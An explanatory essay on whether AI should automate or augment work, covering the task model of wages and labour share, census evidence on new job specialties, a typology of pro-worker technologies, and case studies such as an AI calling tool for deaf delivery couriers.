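# Should AI Augment or Automate Work? Which Forms of Augmentation Are Desirable and Sustainable

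## What do automation and augmentation mean, and what would make augmentation last?

A machine automates paid work when it takes over a task that people did, and augments it when it makes people better at their tasks or able to do new ones. The distinction between automation and augmentation dates from the early decades of computing. It has become a policy question because companies can now build artificial intelligence (AI) for either purpose in many occupations, and some economists want governments to favour augmentation.

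### One job and three tools

The United States had 161,000 aircraft mechanics in 2024, with median pay of $79,000. To be certified, they must pass federal exams, which they can take after an approved course or enough supervised work. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) imagine three AI tools that an airline might buy for its mechanics.

The Automator is a hard hat with cameras, microphones and heat sensors. It directs the wearer through each inspection and repair, so the wearer only needs to be able to handle basic tools and follow instructions. Its developers hope to replace the wearer with a robot eventually. The Assistant is for trained mechanics, who upload diagnostic data, photographs and notes. The software recommends tests and procedures, completes the regulatory paperwork and generates practice cases. With it, mechanics work faster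 and can handle rare faults they couldn't before. Liftoff trains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft, work that hardly anyone does yet, and then supports them on site.

A task is a unit of work that a person or a machine can perform, such as reading a sensor log, diagnosing a fault or replacing a pump. A job is a set of tasks. The Automator automates diagnosis and leaves the manual work to people. The Assistant mainly helps mechanics work faster, though it also expands what they can attempt. Liftoff makes a new task possible.

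Whether pay rises or falls depends largely on expertise, the know-how that a task requires. Expertise earns a good wage only if valuable work depends on it and few people have it. Acemoglu and colleagues compare school crossing guards with air traffic controllers, who do much the same job for planes. Almost any able-bodied adult can learn to be a crossing guard in one to three days, and the job typically pays around $40,000 a year. Controllers need two to four years of college-level classes and thousands of hours of apprenticeship, and they earn about $145,000. With the Automator, airlines would still need faults diagnosed, but the skill would no longer be scarce. Mechanics' pay would fall even if the robots never arrived and airlines hired more people.

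The labour share is the part of income that goes to workers as pay. The rest goes to the owners of capital, such as machines and software. If an airline's maintenance division adds $100 million of value in a year and pays its workers $60 million, its labour share is 60 per cent. The Automator moves a task from mechanics to software, so more of the value goes to whoever owns the software, and the labour share falls even if output rises. Liftoff adds tasks for workers, which raises the share. A tool that only makes people faster at their existing tasks doesn't change how tasks are divided between workers and software, so the share stays roughly the same.

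Workers also don't all gain or lose together. The Assistant lets novices attempt repairs that airlines used to reserve for veterans, which benefits the novices but has mixed effects on the veterans. Even the Automator would open the mechanic's job to people who would otherwise earn less elsewhere. Anyone who calls a tool augmenting therefore needs to say whose task it helps with and who gains.

### Three meanings of "augmentation"

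People disagree about augmentation partly because they use the word differently. Engineers tend to compare the machine with human abilities, so that a machine augments people if it does something no unaided human can do, and automates if it copies something humans already do. The journalist John Markoff made this distinction in his book *Machines of Loving Grace*. *The Turing Transformation* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2023) uses his definition to argue against relying on it.

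For economists, a machine augments workers if it raises the demand for their labour or the value of what they know. Such a machine complements workers, whereas one that makes them easier to do without is a substitute. Economists also have a narrower technical term, "labour-augmenting", for any tool that makes workers more productive at tasks they already perform. Such a tool can lower pay. An electrician with a powered cable stripper finishes sooner, but if the price of an installation falls faster than the number of installations rises, electricians earn less.

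A third usage comes from analysts who study logs of people working with AI. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) sorted conversations with Claude, the AI model that their employer, Anthropic, develops. They counted a conversation as augmentation if the person refined a draft with the model, learned something from it or had it check their work, and as automation if the person mostly handed the task over. This measures how involved people were during the conversation, but Handa and colleagues could not observe what people did with the output.

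This usage is easy to confuse with the economists' one. In a March report on Claude usage, Anthropic (2026) defines augmentation as "collaborative interaction where the AI complements the user's abilities", which sounds like a statement about labour demand. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) found that in conversations about better-paid work, Claude produced more and users also contributed more. Anthropic infers that if people stay involved in the most valuable tasks, the pattern "looks more labor-augmenting than labor-displacing". That may be right, but conversation logs contain no data on wages or hiring, and a person can be deeply involved in work that pays less than it used to.

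In one call centre for software support, an AI assistant listens to calls and suggests replies that agents are free to ignore. This is automation by the engineers' standard, because skilled agents already work out the right answers themselves, and Agrawal and colleagues classify it that way. It is augmentation by the log analysts' standard if the agent weighs and adapts the suggestions. The answer by the economists' standard depends on the agent, and Agrawal and colleagues also note that automation for one worker can be augmentation for another. The newest and least productive agents became substantially more productive, while the best gained little or nothing, which narrowed the gap between them. If the company had been paying its best agents for knowing the answers, those agents have lost part of their advantage.

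Conversely, a technology can count as augmentation by the engineers' standard and still displace workers. Computers meet that standard because they store and transmit information in ways that no human can. But Agrawal and colleagues hold computerisation partly responsible for wider inequality, because it made highly educated workers more productive while displacing people from routine clerical, bookkeeping and factory tasks.

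### From Licklider to the Turing Trap

The idea that computers should work with people is older than the economic research on augmentation. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) proposed a partnership in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. Licklider's evidence was a record of his own working hours from 1957. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time had gone on getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours converting six sets of experimental results into comparable form, then needed only a few seconds to see what they meant. Licklider knew that one man's observations of himself were weak evidence, but people who defend augmentation still describe much the same division of labour.

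Licklider distinguished this partnership from systems that engineers had meant to automate fully and could not. Operators of those systems handle the functions that "it proved infeasible to automate", and they help the machine more than it helps them. The person under the Automator's hard hat is in that position. Licklider also did not expect the partnership to be permanent, and thought it entirely possible that machines would in time outdo the human brain at most of its functions. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would be able to do much militarily significant thinking alone by 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

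Two years later, *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962), a report for the Air Force, turned augmentation into a research programme aimed at increasing a person's capability to approach, understand and solve complex problems. The published version, *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (Engelbart, 1963), treats a person and their tools, language, working methods and training as a single system. Engelbart imagined a typewriter that could copy and rearrange old passages. Easier redrafting would change how its owner planned and thought, and these new habits would make other new procedures practical. In this framework, training is as much a means of augmentation as the equipment is, so a tool that spares people the training adds equipment to the system but removes some of the training.

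Licklider and Engelbart were concerned with how well people think. *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) applied the contrast between automation and augmentation to pay and power. The title refers to Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to call a machine intelligent if nobody could tell its answers from a human's. Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, argues that this ambition hurts workers. An employer who can replace workers with machines that imitate them has little reason to concede much on wages. But if a machine helps people do things they never could before, the employer still needs those people, and they can insist on a share of the proceeds.

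Ownership makes the difference larger. Nobody can legally transfer the knowledge in a worker's head, so the worker keeps the bargaining power it brings. A company that encodes that knowledge in software can own, sell and concentrate it. Brynjolfsson grants that a government could in principle share out the income of a fully automated economy, but the recipients would be in a weak position if those in control of the technology later changed the terms. Economic power also tends to bring political power. The trap is that people without power have no way to improve their lot.

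Brynjolfsson adds that imitating humans is the less valuable goal. If an inventor had automated every job in Greece 3,500 years ago, the Greeks would have had leisure and plenty of clay pots, but their health and living standards would have been far below today's, because most of the value created since then comes from goods and services that did not exist at the time.

The argument about bargaining depends on Brynjolfsson's move from the engineers' meaning of augmentation (the machine enables something new) to the economists' (people become complements to the machine). Sometimes this move is sound. Jet engines greatly raised the number of passenger-miles a pilot could fly in an hour, and demand for air travel grew so much that airlines employed more pilots. Computerisation fits less well, since the people who gained from the new capability were often not the people who had been doing the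 work. Brynjolfsson accepts that most technologies have elements of both automation and augmentation, and that much depends on how firms deploy them.

Economists disagree about how much the distinction between automation and augmentation matters. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that only one of the five kinds of technology they distinguish, the kind that creates new expert tasks, is unambiguously good for workers, while automation devalues the expertise people earn their living from. They believe that markets underinvest in such "pro-worker AI" and that policy should steer developers and employers towards it. Agrawal and colleagues argue that automating a scarce skill can open better work to the many people who lack it, which they call the Turing Transformation. They want researchers and policymakers to judge AI by who gains and who loses, whether or not it imitates a human task.

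### Three tests of lasting augmentation

A tool's effects on workers may change in the decade after a company adopts it. Navigation software and ride-hailing apps replaced the taxi driver's expert knowledge of routes and let almost anyone with a car and a phone compete. Between 2000 and 2018, the number of taxi and chauffeur drivers in the United States rose by around 60 per cent, while their earnings fell relative to the average. These tools augmented the newcomers, but driverless taxis are now spreading through American cities, and Acemoglu and colleagues warn that they could put those same drivers out of work.

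"Sustainable" here means durable, not environmentally friendly. Augmentation is sustainable if its benefits last as AI improves and it does not erode the skills, training routes and consent it depends on.

The most basic test of whether augmentation will last is whether people still add value as the AI improves. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August 2026 the company's interactive AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step work, were logging six hours for every hour that employees worked. Output per person had risen, and human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. This scarcity makes human attention valuable, but only while a person's review still improves the result, and a better agent may need less review. As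 an AI developer, Anthropic is an unusual workplace, although Wilmers and colleagues think it could be a leading indicator for others.

Skills and the ways people learn them also have to survive. Mechanics learn to judge a diagnosis by making many of them, at first under supervision. If software takes over the beginners' share of that work, the judgement of today's experts may become scarcer and better paid while nobody learns to replace them, so people would keep adding value for only a generation. The imaginary Assistant guards against this with its practice cases, but real employers may not. Wilmers and colleagues found that junior posts made up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring, and that hiring managers put more weight on autonomy and judgement than on technical knowledge. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which draws on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, describes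 few layoffs but reduced hiring. Neither finding shows a loss of skill, but cuts that fall on beginners remove the jobs in which people used to acquire it.

Finally, workers have to accept the jobs that result, because they can strike, leave or quietly refuse to use the tool. Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors, which saved them time, but resisted AI with a prolonged strike in 2023 because it threatened to devalue storytelling itself. Using AI does not always reassure workers. Acemoglu and colleagues cite survey figures in which 42 per cent of American workers who used AI on the job expected it to reduce their future opportunities, against 30 per cent of those who did not use it. Anthropic's June report provides partly contrary evidence. Among about 9,700 Claude users, those who delegated most to the AI were the most optimistic about their pay, job security and sense of meaning,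 while early-career workers worried most about losing their jobs. These were regular users of one product, and about 30 per cent of them worked in computing and mathematical occupations, which account for 4 per cent of American employment.

A design can do well on one count and badly on the others. If robots stayed clumsy, the Automator's wearers would go on adding value for decades, because work on aircraft would still require human hands. But the hangar's workers would no longer have the diagnostic skill, and certified mechanics would have good reason to fight the tool from the start.

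## How do automation and new tasks change wages and labour's share of income?

Automation pushes pay up by cutting the cost of production, so the economy produces more, and pushes it down by leaving people with fewer tasks to earn a living from. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed a task model that shows when each effect is stronger. Much of the case for steering AI towards augmentation rests on this model, and its simplest version needs only a little algebra.

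### The task model

We can place all the tasks in an economy on a line from 0 to 1, with the tasks best suited to machines on the left. Machines do the tasks from 0 to I and people do the rest. If I is 0.4, machines do 40 per cent of the tasks.

The tasks combine into output through a Cobb-Douglas formula, a standard assumption in economics under which buyers spend a fixed share of their money on each input, whatever it costs. If the price of diagnosing a fault halves, airlines buy twice as much diagnosis and spend the same on it as before. With K machines spread evenly over the machines' tasks and L workers spread evenly over the people's tasks, output Y is

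Y = A × (K / I)^I × (L / (1 − I))^(1 − I)

where A stands for how good machines and people are at the tasks they do.

Every task receives the same spending, and people do a fraction 1 − I of the tasks, so they receive that fraction of all income:

labour share = 1 − I

Total pay is therefore (1 − I) × Y. Dividing by the number of workers gives the wage:

wage = (1 − I) × output per worker

Automation moves I to the right. The first term shrinks because workers now share a smaller slice of income (the displacement effect). The second term grows because firms adopt a machine only if it does the task more cheaply (the productivity effect). This simple version assumes everyone has a job, so displacement lowers pay but doesn't cause unemployment. Workers who lose a task move into the remaining ones, where each additional worker adds less value.

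New tasks have the opposite effect to automation. When people take up work that did not exist before, such as maintaining spacecraft, they do a larger share of all tasks and labour's share of income rises. This is called the reinstatement effect. The model keeps the total number of tasks constant by dropping an old task that machines did for each new one that people take up.

### So-so automation

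Suppose at first that the number of machines is fixed. For a small increase in I, written dI, the change in wages is about

change in log wage ≈ s × dI − dI / (1 − I)

The formula gives the percentage change in wages, since small changes in a logarithm are roughly percentage changes. The letter s is the cost saving on the newly automated task, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of the cost of using people to the cost of using machines. The first term is the productivity effect. A saving of s on a fraction dI of all tasks raises output by s × dI. The second term is the displacement effect. It is larger than dI because people were already doing only some of the tasks, so a fraction dI of all tasks is a larger fraction of theirs.

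In a hypothetical economy with a labour share of 0.60, machines take over another 5 per cent of all tasks at a saving of s = 0.3, which means that they cost about 26 per cent less than the people they replace. Output rises by 0.3 × 0.05, or about 1.5 per cent. The displacement effect is 0.05 / 0.60, or about 8.3 per cent, so wages fall by about 7 per cent despite the rise in output. The labour share drops from 60 to 55 per cent. These figures are approximate. In a full calculation, wages fall slightly further because firms have to spread the same machines over more tasks, which shrinks the saving.

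Wages rise only if s exceeds 1 / (1 − I), which is 1.67 in this economy. This means the machine would have to cost less than about 19 per cent of what the workers cost. The condition becomes harder to meet as automation advances. If people do only 30 per cent of the tasks, the machine would have to cost less than 4 per cent of what they cost.

Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so automation" for machines that are just good enough for firms to adopt but save them little. Self-checkout tills and automated telephone menus are common examples. If the machine in the example saved only 5 per cent, output would rise by a quarter of one per cent and wages would fall by about 8 per cent. A mediocre machine displaces as much labour as an excellent one that takes over the same tasks, but it produces little new income to offset the loss. Workers as a group are therefore worse off with the mediocre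 machine. Firms may even adopt machines that save society nothing, for instance to weaken their workers' bargaining power or because the tax system favours equipment.

New tasks could make up the loss. If people took up new tasks equal to 5 per cent of the line, the labour share would return to 60 per cent and workers would keep their part of the productivity gain. About 4 per cent would be enough to stop wages from falling. But this only works if people can do the new tasks more cheaply than machines, because otherwise firms would automate those tasks too.

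### What changes when firms can add machines

Automation gives firms new uses for machines, which raises what owners can charge for them, so over time investors build more. Suppose they keep building until the rental rate, the yearly cost of using a machine, returns to its original level.

Workers then do better. Owners earn the same on each machine as before, so the whole cost saving has to go to workers. In the example, the saving is 1.5 per cent of output, and wages made up 60 per cent of output, so wages rise by 1.5 / 0.60, or 2.5 per cent. The general formula is

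change in log wage ≈ s × dI / (1 − I)

which is positive whenever the machine is cheaper at all. The investment needed is large. The stock of machines has to grow by about a quarter, and output grows by about 11 per cent, though much of that goes to pay for the extra machines. The labour share still falls to 55 per cent, so wages and the labour share move in opposite directions. So-so automation no longer lowers the wage, but it raises it by very little.

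This result depends on there being only one kind of worker, who can move to any remaining task. Suppose instead that mechanics and nurses each do 30 per cent of all tasks, that neither can do the other's work, and that all the newly automated tasks were done by mechanics. Nurses keep all their tasks in an economy that produces 11 per cent more, so their pay rises by 11 per cent. The larger economy also raises mechanics' pay, but losing a sixth of their tasks lowers it by about 17 per cent, so overall it falls by about 6 per cent. The average worker's pay still rises by 2.5 per cent.

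| 5% of tasks automated, s = 0.3 | Output | Wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of machines, one kind of worker | +1.5% | −7% | 60% to 55% |
| Machines added at a fixed rental rate, one kind of worker | +11% | +2.5% | 60% to 55% |
| Machines added at a fixed rental rate, two kinds of worker | +11% | −6% for mechanics, +11% for nurses | 60% to 55% |

Mechanics would gain only if the machine cost less than about 37 per cent of what their labour costs. For a smaller occupation, the machine would have to be even cheaper, because the same amount of lost work is a larger share of the occupation's total, while the benefits still go to everyone. Retraining reduces the loss, but a 50-year-old mechanic who becomes a nurse gives up most of what made him well paid.

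In Britain in the late eighteenth century, new spinning machines made yarn cheap, which increased the demand for weavers to use it. Factories then mechanised weaving too, and weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the early nineteenth century, as Acemoglu and colleagues recount. The mills didn't need the weavers' skill and hired children and unmarried women at low pay.

The model's most important simplification is that it fixes the share of spending on each task. If demand for a task barely grows when its price falls, people spend less on automated tasks and more on those humans still do, which helps sustain the labour share. Demand can also grow faster than productivity, as it did for pilots after the jet engine. In a survey of the empirical research, Restrepo finds wide qualitative support for task models and the displacement effect, though the evidence is stronger on the direction of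 the effects than on their size.

### Labour's share since the Industrial Revolution

In United States manufacturing, labour's share of value added fell from 74 per cent in 1981 to 46 per cent in 2016. Acemoglu and colleagues cite these figures and a smaller fall for the whole country, from 58 to 52 per cent of national income. The average wage equals labour's share times output per worker, so output per manufacturing worker had to rise by about 60 per cent over those 35 years just to keep average pay from falling.

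Automation probably explains much of the fall in labour's share of income in manufacturing. Robots took over painting, welding and sorting, and Acemoglu and Restrepo found that blue-collar workers' earnings fell in the local labour markets where firms installed the most robots. But a falling labour share doesn't prove that machines took over tasks. In 2020, Autor and other economists linked it to the rise of "superstar" firms, which make large profits with relatively few workers. The simple task model has no such profits, so all income in it goes to either workers or the owners of machines.

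Over a longer period, automation has not pushed the labour share steadily down. In the United States, the share rose during the first eight decades of the twentieth century, while factories, farms and offices mechanised. Rich countries also have more machines than poor ones, but their labour shares tend to be higher. In 2020 workers received 60.5 per cent of output in Northern America and 43.4 per cent in Northern Africa. (The comparison is rough, because many people in poorer countries work for themselves, and statisticians have to estimate how much of their income counts as pay.)

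Higher productivity can't explain this by itself, because in the model it raises wages but leaves the labour share at 1 − I. Another possible explanation is that automation in one industry creates skilled work in others, such as designing and repairing the machines. This clearly happens, but studies of the United States since the Second World War tend to find that it had a fairly small effect. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that new expert tasks did most to offset automation. In nineteenth-century Britain, these included technical work in new industries, clerical and accounting posts, and railway jobs with above-average pay.

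### New work since 1940

Until recently, economists had little direct evidence about new tasks. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*, found some in the indexes that clerks at the US Census Bureau use to classify jobs. Americans describe their occupation to the census in their own words, and the clerks match each answer to a list of about 30,000 job titles. When the clerks keep seeing a title that doesn't match anything on the list, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. "Airplane designer" first appeared in the 1950 index, "Mental-health counselor" in the 1970 index and "Cybersecurity analyst" in the 2018 index. Autor and colleagues compared successive editions and discarded reworded titles to date the arrival of new specialties over eight decades.

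By one estimate, roughly 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 were in job specialties that the Census Bureau had added since 1940. The share was 74 per cent among professionals and 46 per cent among production workers.

The figure is approximate because the Census Bureau does not publish how many people hold each title. Autor and colleagues assume that if a third of an occupation's titles are new, a third of its workers hold them. They checked this against the 1940 census, whose original answers are now public. Occupations with more new titles did have more workers in new work, but the relationship was weaker than one for one, which suggests that the method may overstate new work in the occupations with the most new titles.

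New job titles usually reflect specialised know-how, but not always a new activity. People served wine long before "Sommelier" entered the index in 2010, and fingernail technicians, added in 2000, specialise in what had been a small part of a beautician's work. In 1940, people in newly listed specialties earned about 6 per cent more than similar workers in the same broad occupation. They may have earned a premium for scarce expertise, or they may have been more able.

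Researchers can't use the indexes to measure how much old work disappeared, because the Census Bureau rarely removes a title that might come back. To compare the effects of automation and augmentation, Autor and colleagues used the text of American patents issued since 1920. They counted a patent as automation if its wording resembled a description of what workers in an occupation do, and as augmentation if it resembled the titles that describe what the occupation produces. For example, a 1976 patent for automatic mail processing counted as automation for mail handlers, and a 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails counted as augmentation for beauticians. This is another meaning of augmentation, in which the invention improves or extends what an occupation offers, whether or not it helps the workers.

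Many occupations were exposed to both augmentation and automation patents. New job titles appeared where augmentation patents were common, while automation patents did not predict them. An occupation with 10 per cent more exposure to augmentation gained about 0.36 per cent in employment over a decade, and one with 10 per cent more exposure to automation lost about 0.42 per cent. Growing occupations might attract inventors, which would make augmentation appear to increase employment more than it does. Autor and colleagues therefore based these estimates on inventions that followed from breakthroughs two decades earlier, because later hiring could not have caused those breakthroughs.

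These estimates compare occupations, so they can't show whether automation reduced employment overall. Katja Mann and Lukas Püttmann compared places and found that service employment grew faster in areas more exposed to automation patents. Both results can be true if people who lose work in one occupation, or their neighbours, find work in another. That would fit the model with several kinds of worker, in which the losses fall on particular groups and the gains spread more widely.

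From 1940 to 1980, new work was spread across occupations in much the same way as existing work, so as firms automated some factory and office jobs, new ones appeared at similar pay. Bookkeepers, secretaries, mechanics and foremen were among the occupations that quickly added both jobs and job titles. After 1980, new work stopped appearing in middle-paid production and clerical jobs. New professional work took its place for people with a college education, while new work for those without one was mostly in low-paid personal and health services.

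Demographic change and trade also affected where new work appeared. An ageing population and other demographic changes raised demand for care and personal services, and new specialties appeared there even though few inventions augmented the work. Competition from Chinese imports slowed the creation of new work in the occupations it hit, so those workers lost both jobs and the specialties that might have replaced them. Automation also seems to have become more damaging to employment. Autor and colleagues estimate that 10 per cent more exposure to automation reduced an occupation's employment by about 0.4 per cent per decade before 1980 and about 0.5 per cent per decade afterwards, while the benefit from augmentation fell by about two-fifths. The earlier loss is less certain, because they can't distinguish it from zero when they compare only occupations within the same broad group. They caution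 that their measures are too new for firm conclusions about such long periods.

### From past automation to AI

History gives us good reason to doubt that AI must end paid work just because it automates many tasks. Earlier machines took over most of what people once did for a living, but new kinds of work employed far more people than anyone in 1940 could have predicted. There is also good reason to doubt that the people who lose tasks will get the new ones, because most of the new work since 1980 went to people with more education than the factory and office workers whose jobs firms had automated.

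But new tasks have kept appearing in the past, and nothing in the task model guarantees that they will keep pace with automation. Reinstatement depends on people having an advantage in the new tasks. They had one over looms and mail sorters, which did a single job, and over conventional computers, which needed explicit rules. Much of the professional work that grew after 1980 calls for judgement that programmers could not reduce to rules. AI systems learn from examples and can do some of that work, so they may compete with people for new tasks soon after those tasks appear. Acemoglu and colleagues think AI that surpasses people at everything is a distant prospect. They expect most expert work to keep requiring human judgement, but the evidence up to 2018 can't test that expectation.

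The effect on wages also depends on how quickly AI takes over tasks. The model compares an economy before and after automation, but investors, workers and schools need years to adjust. If automation is fast, the case in which the number of machines is fixed and wages fall may describe the first years better than the case in which everything has adjusted.

Autor and colleagues leave open whether AI will shift the balance towards automation, and which new specialties it will create. Census job titles will be slow to show this because they can lag new work by decades. The Wright brothers gave their occupation as "Inventor, aeroplane" in 1910, but "Airplane designer" did not enter the census index until 1950. "Artificial intelligence specialist" entered it in 2000, more than forty years after the field began.

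## Which kinds of AI make workers' expertise more valuable?

If new expert tasks did most to support labour's share of income in the past, AI that creates more of them should benefit workers. Acemoglu and colleagues define a pro-worker technology as one that makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. A tool must do both, so software that lets people do more but makes their expertise less valuable does not qualify.

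Skills here are broad abilities, such as analytical reasoning, leadership or dexterity, that people can take from one job to another and that tend to keep their value. Expertise is know-how for a narrow set of tasks, such as welding or translating, and a single invention can destroy its market value. Knowing a foreign language is still useful, for example, but AI translation threatens the livelihoods of professional translators, and the number of translators in the United States has begun to fall.

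### Five kinds of technology

Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies into five kinds and take most of their examples from an electrician's work. Labour-augmenting tools, such as the powered cable stripper, make workers faster at their existing tasks. Capital-augmenting technologies make a machine better at what it already does, for example by making the cable stripper lighter and faster. A robot that installs cable by itself would be an automating technology.

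An expertise-levelling technology lets people do a task that used to need someone more expert. With a pulse oximeter, a medical technician can quickly read a patient's blood oxygen. Before, one person had to draw blood, another had to analyse it, and a doctor or nurse had to interpret the result. A task-creating technology gives workers new tasks to learn. Ethernet networks, fibre-optic cable and heating systems that respond to whether a room is occupied made buildings more complicated, and electricians had to learn to plan, install and maintain these systems.

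| Kind of technology | Output per hour | Value of expertise | Labour share | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | Rises | Could rise or fall | Roughly unchanged | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting | Rises | Could rise or fall | Roughly unchanged | Ambiguous |
| Automating | Rises | Falls | Falls | No |
| Expertise-levelling | Rises | Rises for newcomers, may fall for incumbents | Could rise or fall | Ambiguous |
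| Task-creating | Rises | Rises | Rises | Yes |

All five raise productivity, so a company's productivity gain doesn't by itself show that its workers' expertise is worth more. The cable stripper requires no new expertise, and electricians' pay can still fall if installations become cheaper.

The "roughly unchanged" entries for the labour share apply only to narrow improvements. Acemoglu and colleagues note that if machines became more productive at every task, firms would also start using them for tasks that people still did, much as with automation. AI developers sell general-purpose models, and an upgrade that makes a model better at the work it already does will often make it good enough for other work too. Few upgrades will therefore be purely capital-augmenting.

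How much automation harms workers depends on which task it takes over. A robot that installs cable makes a whole trade's know-how obsolete if the work takes years to learn. If anyone can learn it in a few hours, workers lose hours of work but very little expertise.

Acemoglu and colleagues call task-creating technology "unambiguously pro-worker" because it creates demand for know-how that hardly anyone has yet. The people who acquire it are scarce, and their arrival does not harm established experts. The title "data scientist", for example, dates from 2008, and American statistical agencies first recognised the occupation in 2018. By 2024, 246,000 people worked in it, with median pay of $113,000.

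New jobs don't always need new expertise, though. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, most of them in warehousing and delivery. Picking goods for an online retailer was arguably a new occupation, but plenty of people could already do it or learn it quickly, so the pay was low. Warehouse automation now threatens many of these jobs.

### The mechanics' tools

Most real technologies combine several kinds, and so do the imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics. The Automator, which directs a wearer with no special training, is almost purely automating, but it would probably make the expertise of pilots and cabin crew more valuable because they would spend less time grounded.

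The Assistant combines automating, labour-augmenting, expertise-levelling and task-creating effects, so its impact on a veteran's pay depends on the relative strength of each. In a hangar where most repairs are routine, veterans would mainly notice the competition from novices, but if unusual faults came up often, they could move on to harder work.

Liftoff, which trains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft, is the clearest pro-worker case because there are almost no spacecraft mechanics for it to undercut. But the demand for spacecraft mechanics comes from the companies that launch rockets. Liftoff prepares people to meet that demand, and by training them faster it also shortens the time their expertise stays scarce. Acemoglu and colleagues foresee that today's trainees may one day resent a "Liftoff II" that helps the next newcomers catch up, but they worry less about this because most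 people dislike competition in practice.

The three economists have also offered simpler tests. At their paper's launch, Autor asked whether a technology makes expertise "more useful, rather than less necessary" (The Hamilton Project, *Event recap—AI + work*, 2026). Johnson told MIT Sloan that expertise tends to gain value when people can do things that humans had not done before. These tests are easy to apply to a hypothetical tool, because its inventors can decide how it affects work, but applying them to a real tool requires measuring its effects.

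### An assistant for electrical engineers

Schneider Electric, a French company that makes and services electrical equipment, has built AI tools for its engineers, which Acemoglu and colleagues call the Electrician's Assistant. A technician can give the assistant a picture of a faulty machine, and it looks for similar problems that experienced electricians have documented, then suggests what to try. Engineers with graduate degrees used to read the sensor data from a client's factory, write a report recommending repairs and translate it into the client's language. The AI now summarises the data, drafts the recommendations and translates the report.

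In the company blog post *Three ways generative AI is helping our services experts become superheroes*, Nelson, Huguet and Abbas (2024) give as their main result that engineers in a remote support team halved the time they spent writing reports, on average. This figure comes from what the engineers said after a few months of use, and there was no comparison group. The engineers also thought their reports had become better and more consistent. They still check every recommendation before a customer sees it.

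Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no data on how the tool affected wages. They expect it to increase demand for engineers and electricians, which should raise their pay. They also expect it to let people take on assignments that were previously too hard for them, which they count as new tasks. Nelson and colleagues mostly describe the automation of drafting, summarising and looking things up, while engineers make the final judgements. This may well leave engineers with more interesting work, but it is not yet evidence that the tool creates new tasks.

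Job losses are less likely at this company because demand for its services is growing faster than it can train experts. Nelson and colleagues write that the tools help it bring in new staff as fast as it needs to. This is good for the recruits, but it also makes the tools partly expertise-levelling, and experienced staff may find their years of practice count for less.

### A calling tool for deaf couriers

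The evidence is much better for a tool on one of China's largest food-delivery platforms. Couriers there often have to phone customers to find the right gate or get into a building, which deaf and hard-of-hearing couriers can't easily do. In mid-2022 the platform gave these couriers an AI calling system. The courier chooses or types a message, such as a request for the door code. The system then phones the customer, explains that the courier has a hearing impairment, and reads the message in a natural-sounding voice.

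*Empowering Inclusive Work* (Chen, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) compared the change in deaf couriers' results after the platform introduced the tool with the change in other couriers' results over the same period. This removes the influence of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a busy season. The comparison would mislead only if something else at the time had helped or hurt deaf couriers in particular.

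Before the tool arrived, deaf couriers earned 10 per cent less per hour than other couriers (Chen and Hoffman, interview with the Hoover Institution, 2026). The platform paid everyone the same rate for an order, so most of the gap came from slower deliveries, and about a tenth of it from fines for bad ratings. Deaf couriers made up for this by working longer hours. They were also much less likely to quit, perhaps because they had fewer alternatives.

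The tool closed about three-quarters of the gap between deaf and other couriers in speed at the customer's end, two-thirds of the gap in bad ratings and one-third of the gap in hourly pay. Deaf couriers went from earning about 90 yuan for every 100 that other couriers earned to a little over 93. Those with profound hearing loss benefited most. The platform also gained, because deaf couriers became more profitable. Its main rival soon introduced a similar tool. Acemoglu and colleagues write that the tool closed the ratings gap entirely, but they cite an earlier version of the study, and the two-thirds figure is more recent.

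The tool is hard to place among the five kinds. Other couriers already phoned customers every day, so the tool helps more people do an existing task. That sounds like expertise-levelling, which Acemoglu and colleagues rate as ambiguous, but they count the tool as pro-worker because phoning takes no real expertise. Once phoning no longer holds deaf couriers back, their experience of the rest of the job is worth more.

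The results support this for the deaf couriers. But because the study compares deaf and hearing couriers, it can't show whether the hearing couriers lost orders to deaf colleagues who now worked faster and for longer. Even if they lost a few, most people would consider the tool a success. A technology that leaves some people worse off misses the "unambiguous" label, but it can still be well worth having.

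### Does spreading expertise make it cheaper?

Joshua Gans, who co-wrote *The Turing Transformation*, thinks the definition of pro-worker technology contains a paradox. If a tool expands workers' capabilities, more people can usually do the work, so the expertise becomes less scarce and its price should fall. It is hard to see how a technology could routinely expand workers' capabilities and also make their expertise more valuable.

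Gans's main example is education. When only a few people could read and write, they benefited greatly. Once schools taught everyone, literacy no longer earned much of a premium. Schools spread a scarce skill, as expertise-levelling tools do, so by the same standard universal education would have mixed effects on workers. Gans can't recall anyone saying that universal education was not pro-worker, and he doubts that Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson believe that.

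"Ambiguous" is a milder criticism than it sounds, because Acemoglu and colleagues say that a technology can fail their definition and still be socially desirable. They even want governments to loosen licensing rules so that nurses and paralegals can do more of the work of doctors and lawyers. They could strongly support mass literacy while accepting that it was bad for scribes.

Their distinction between skills and expertise is a better reply. Literacy is a broad skill that helped people learn many kinds of work besides the scribe's, including the clerical and technical jobs that appeared in the nineteenth century. A tool that identifies which part to replace helps with that one task, but its user may learn nothing useful elsewhere. AI that teaches as well as gives instructions would be more like a school, and the practice cases in the Assistant are an attempt at this.

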